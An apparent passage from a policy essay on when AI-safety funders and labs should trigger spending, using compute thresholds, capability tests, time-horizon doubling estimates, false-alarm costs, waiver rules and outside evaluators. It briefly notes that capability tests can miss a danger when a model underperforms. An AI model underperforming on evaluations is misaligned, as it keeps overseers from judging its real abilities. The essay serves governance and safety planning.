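A spending trigger should depend on something people can measure before the danger arrives. Computing power is useful because a company knows how much it will use before training starts. The European Union's AI Act uses it to identify models that need closer attention. Capability tests measure the danger more directly but come later, and records of misbehavior can come later still. A funder could therefore use computing power as the signal to start hiring and planning, and capability tests as the signal to release most of the money.

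When test results are unclear, the wording of the trigger can decide whether a developer acts. A rule to act if tests show the capability does nothing when the tests are too easy or the model underperforms. A rule to act unless tests rule the capability out requires action even when the results are inconclusive, which is roughly how OpenAI treated Astra in August. Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety because tests can be unclear, and they would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds now than precise ones too late. They also warn that thresholds based on dangerous capabilities can miss harms such as discrimination and misinformation, so a budget tied only to those thresholds might fund no work on these harms.

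Spending has to start early enough for the money to be useful. Suppose a danger begins when AI can complete software tasks that would take a person a working month, about 167 hours, and a defense takes a year to build. If this time horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows about sevenfold in a year, so spending should start when it reaches 24 hours. With a doubling time of 89 days, spending should start at about 10 hours, and with 196 days it could wait until 46 hours.

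Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon passed 10 hours in February 2026. METR's tests at the time were unreliable above 16 hours, so they couldn't have shown the trustees when the horizon reached 24 or 46 hours. The trustees would need harder tests or an earlier trigger. OpenAI's levels also left little time. About seven months passed between its first High cyber launch and its first Critical model, so a defense that takes a year to build would have been about five months late even if work had begun at the High launch.

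Early triggers produce more false alarms, and how many the trustees should accept depends on how much a false alarm costs. Suppose starting the defense early costs them $5 million, and being late would lose as much good as $50 million spent on malaria nets. They should start once the chance of being late otherwise exceeds 10%. If an early start cost $25 million, they should wait until that chance exceeded 50%. Low triggers therefore make sense for cheap steps, such as vetting projects or keeping a list of people to hire, and high ones for large grants.

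Companies also need a rule for when to end a safeguard. If the 20% monitoring overhead applied to all of a company's normal work, a year of monitoring would use as much computing power as ten weeks of normal work. Monitoring that began because of a false alarm, with no review date, could easily cost more than OpenAI's two-week pause, which made headlines.

The remaining choice is who may waive the rule. OpenAI's leaders controlled the chips they had promised to Superalignment, so they could waive the pledge by refusing requests. Anthropic's exception for close competition is better justified, since a careful company that pauses might let a careless one take the lead. But if two companies are level and both have the exception, neither pauses, and the rule fails when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic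 will bring in outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

A narrower exception would depend on how the delay from each safeguard compares with the company's lead. In Gan's baseline, a company six months ahead could halve its capability research for the whole period and still finish first, as long as its rival's schedule did not change. A two-week pause would require almost no lead. A company could therefore give up the right to waive safeguards that cause little delay and keep an exception only for long pauses.

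Outside reviewers can make it harder for companies to hide waivers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research and two other groups examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside, with procedures for resolving disputes. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September calls for independent auditors and a board committee. It doesn't commit the companies to any amount of computing power for safety, so the auditors have no such commitment to check.

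The trustees can write a stricter rule for themselves. They could commit $20 million a year and add $10 million for one year if AISI reports that a new model crosses a capability level the trustees named in advance. Each January they would approve a list of projects for the extra $10 million, so the money could go out within weeks. To waive the increase, two thirds of them would have to vote against it and publish their reasons within 30 days.
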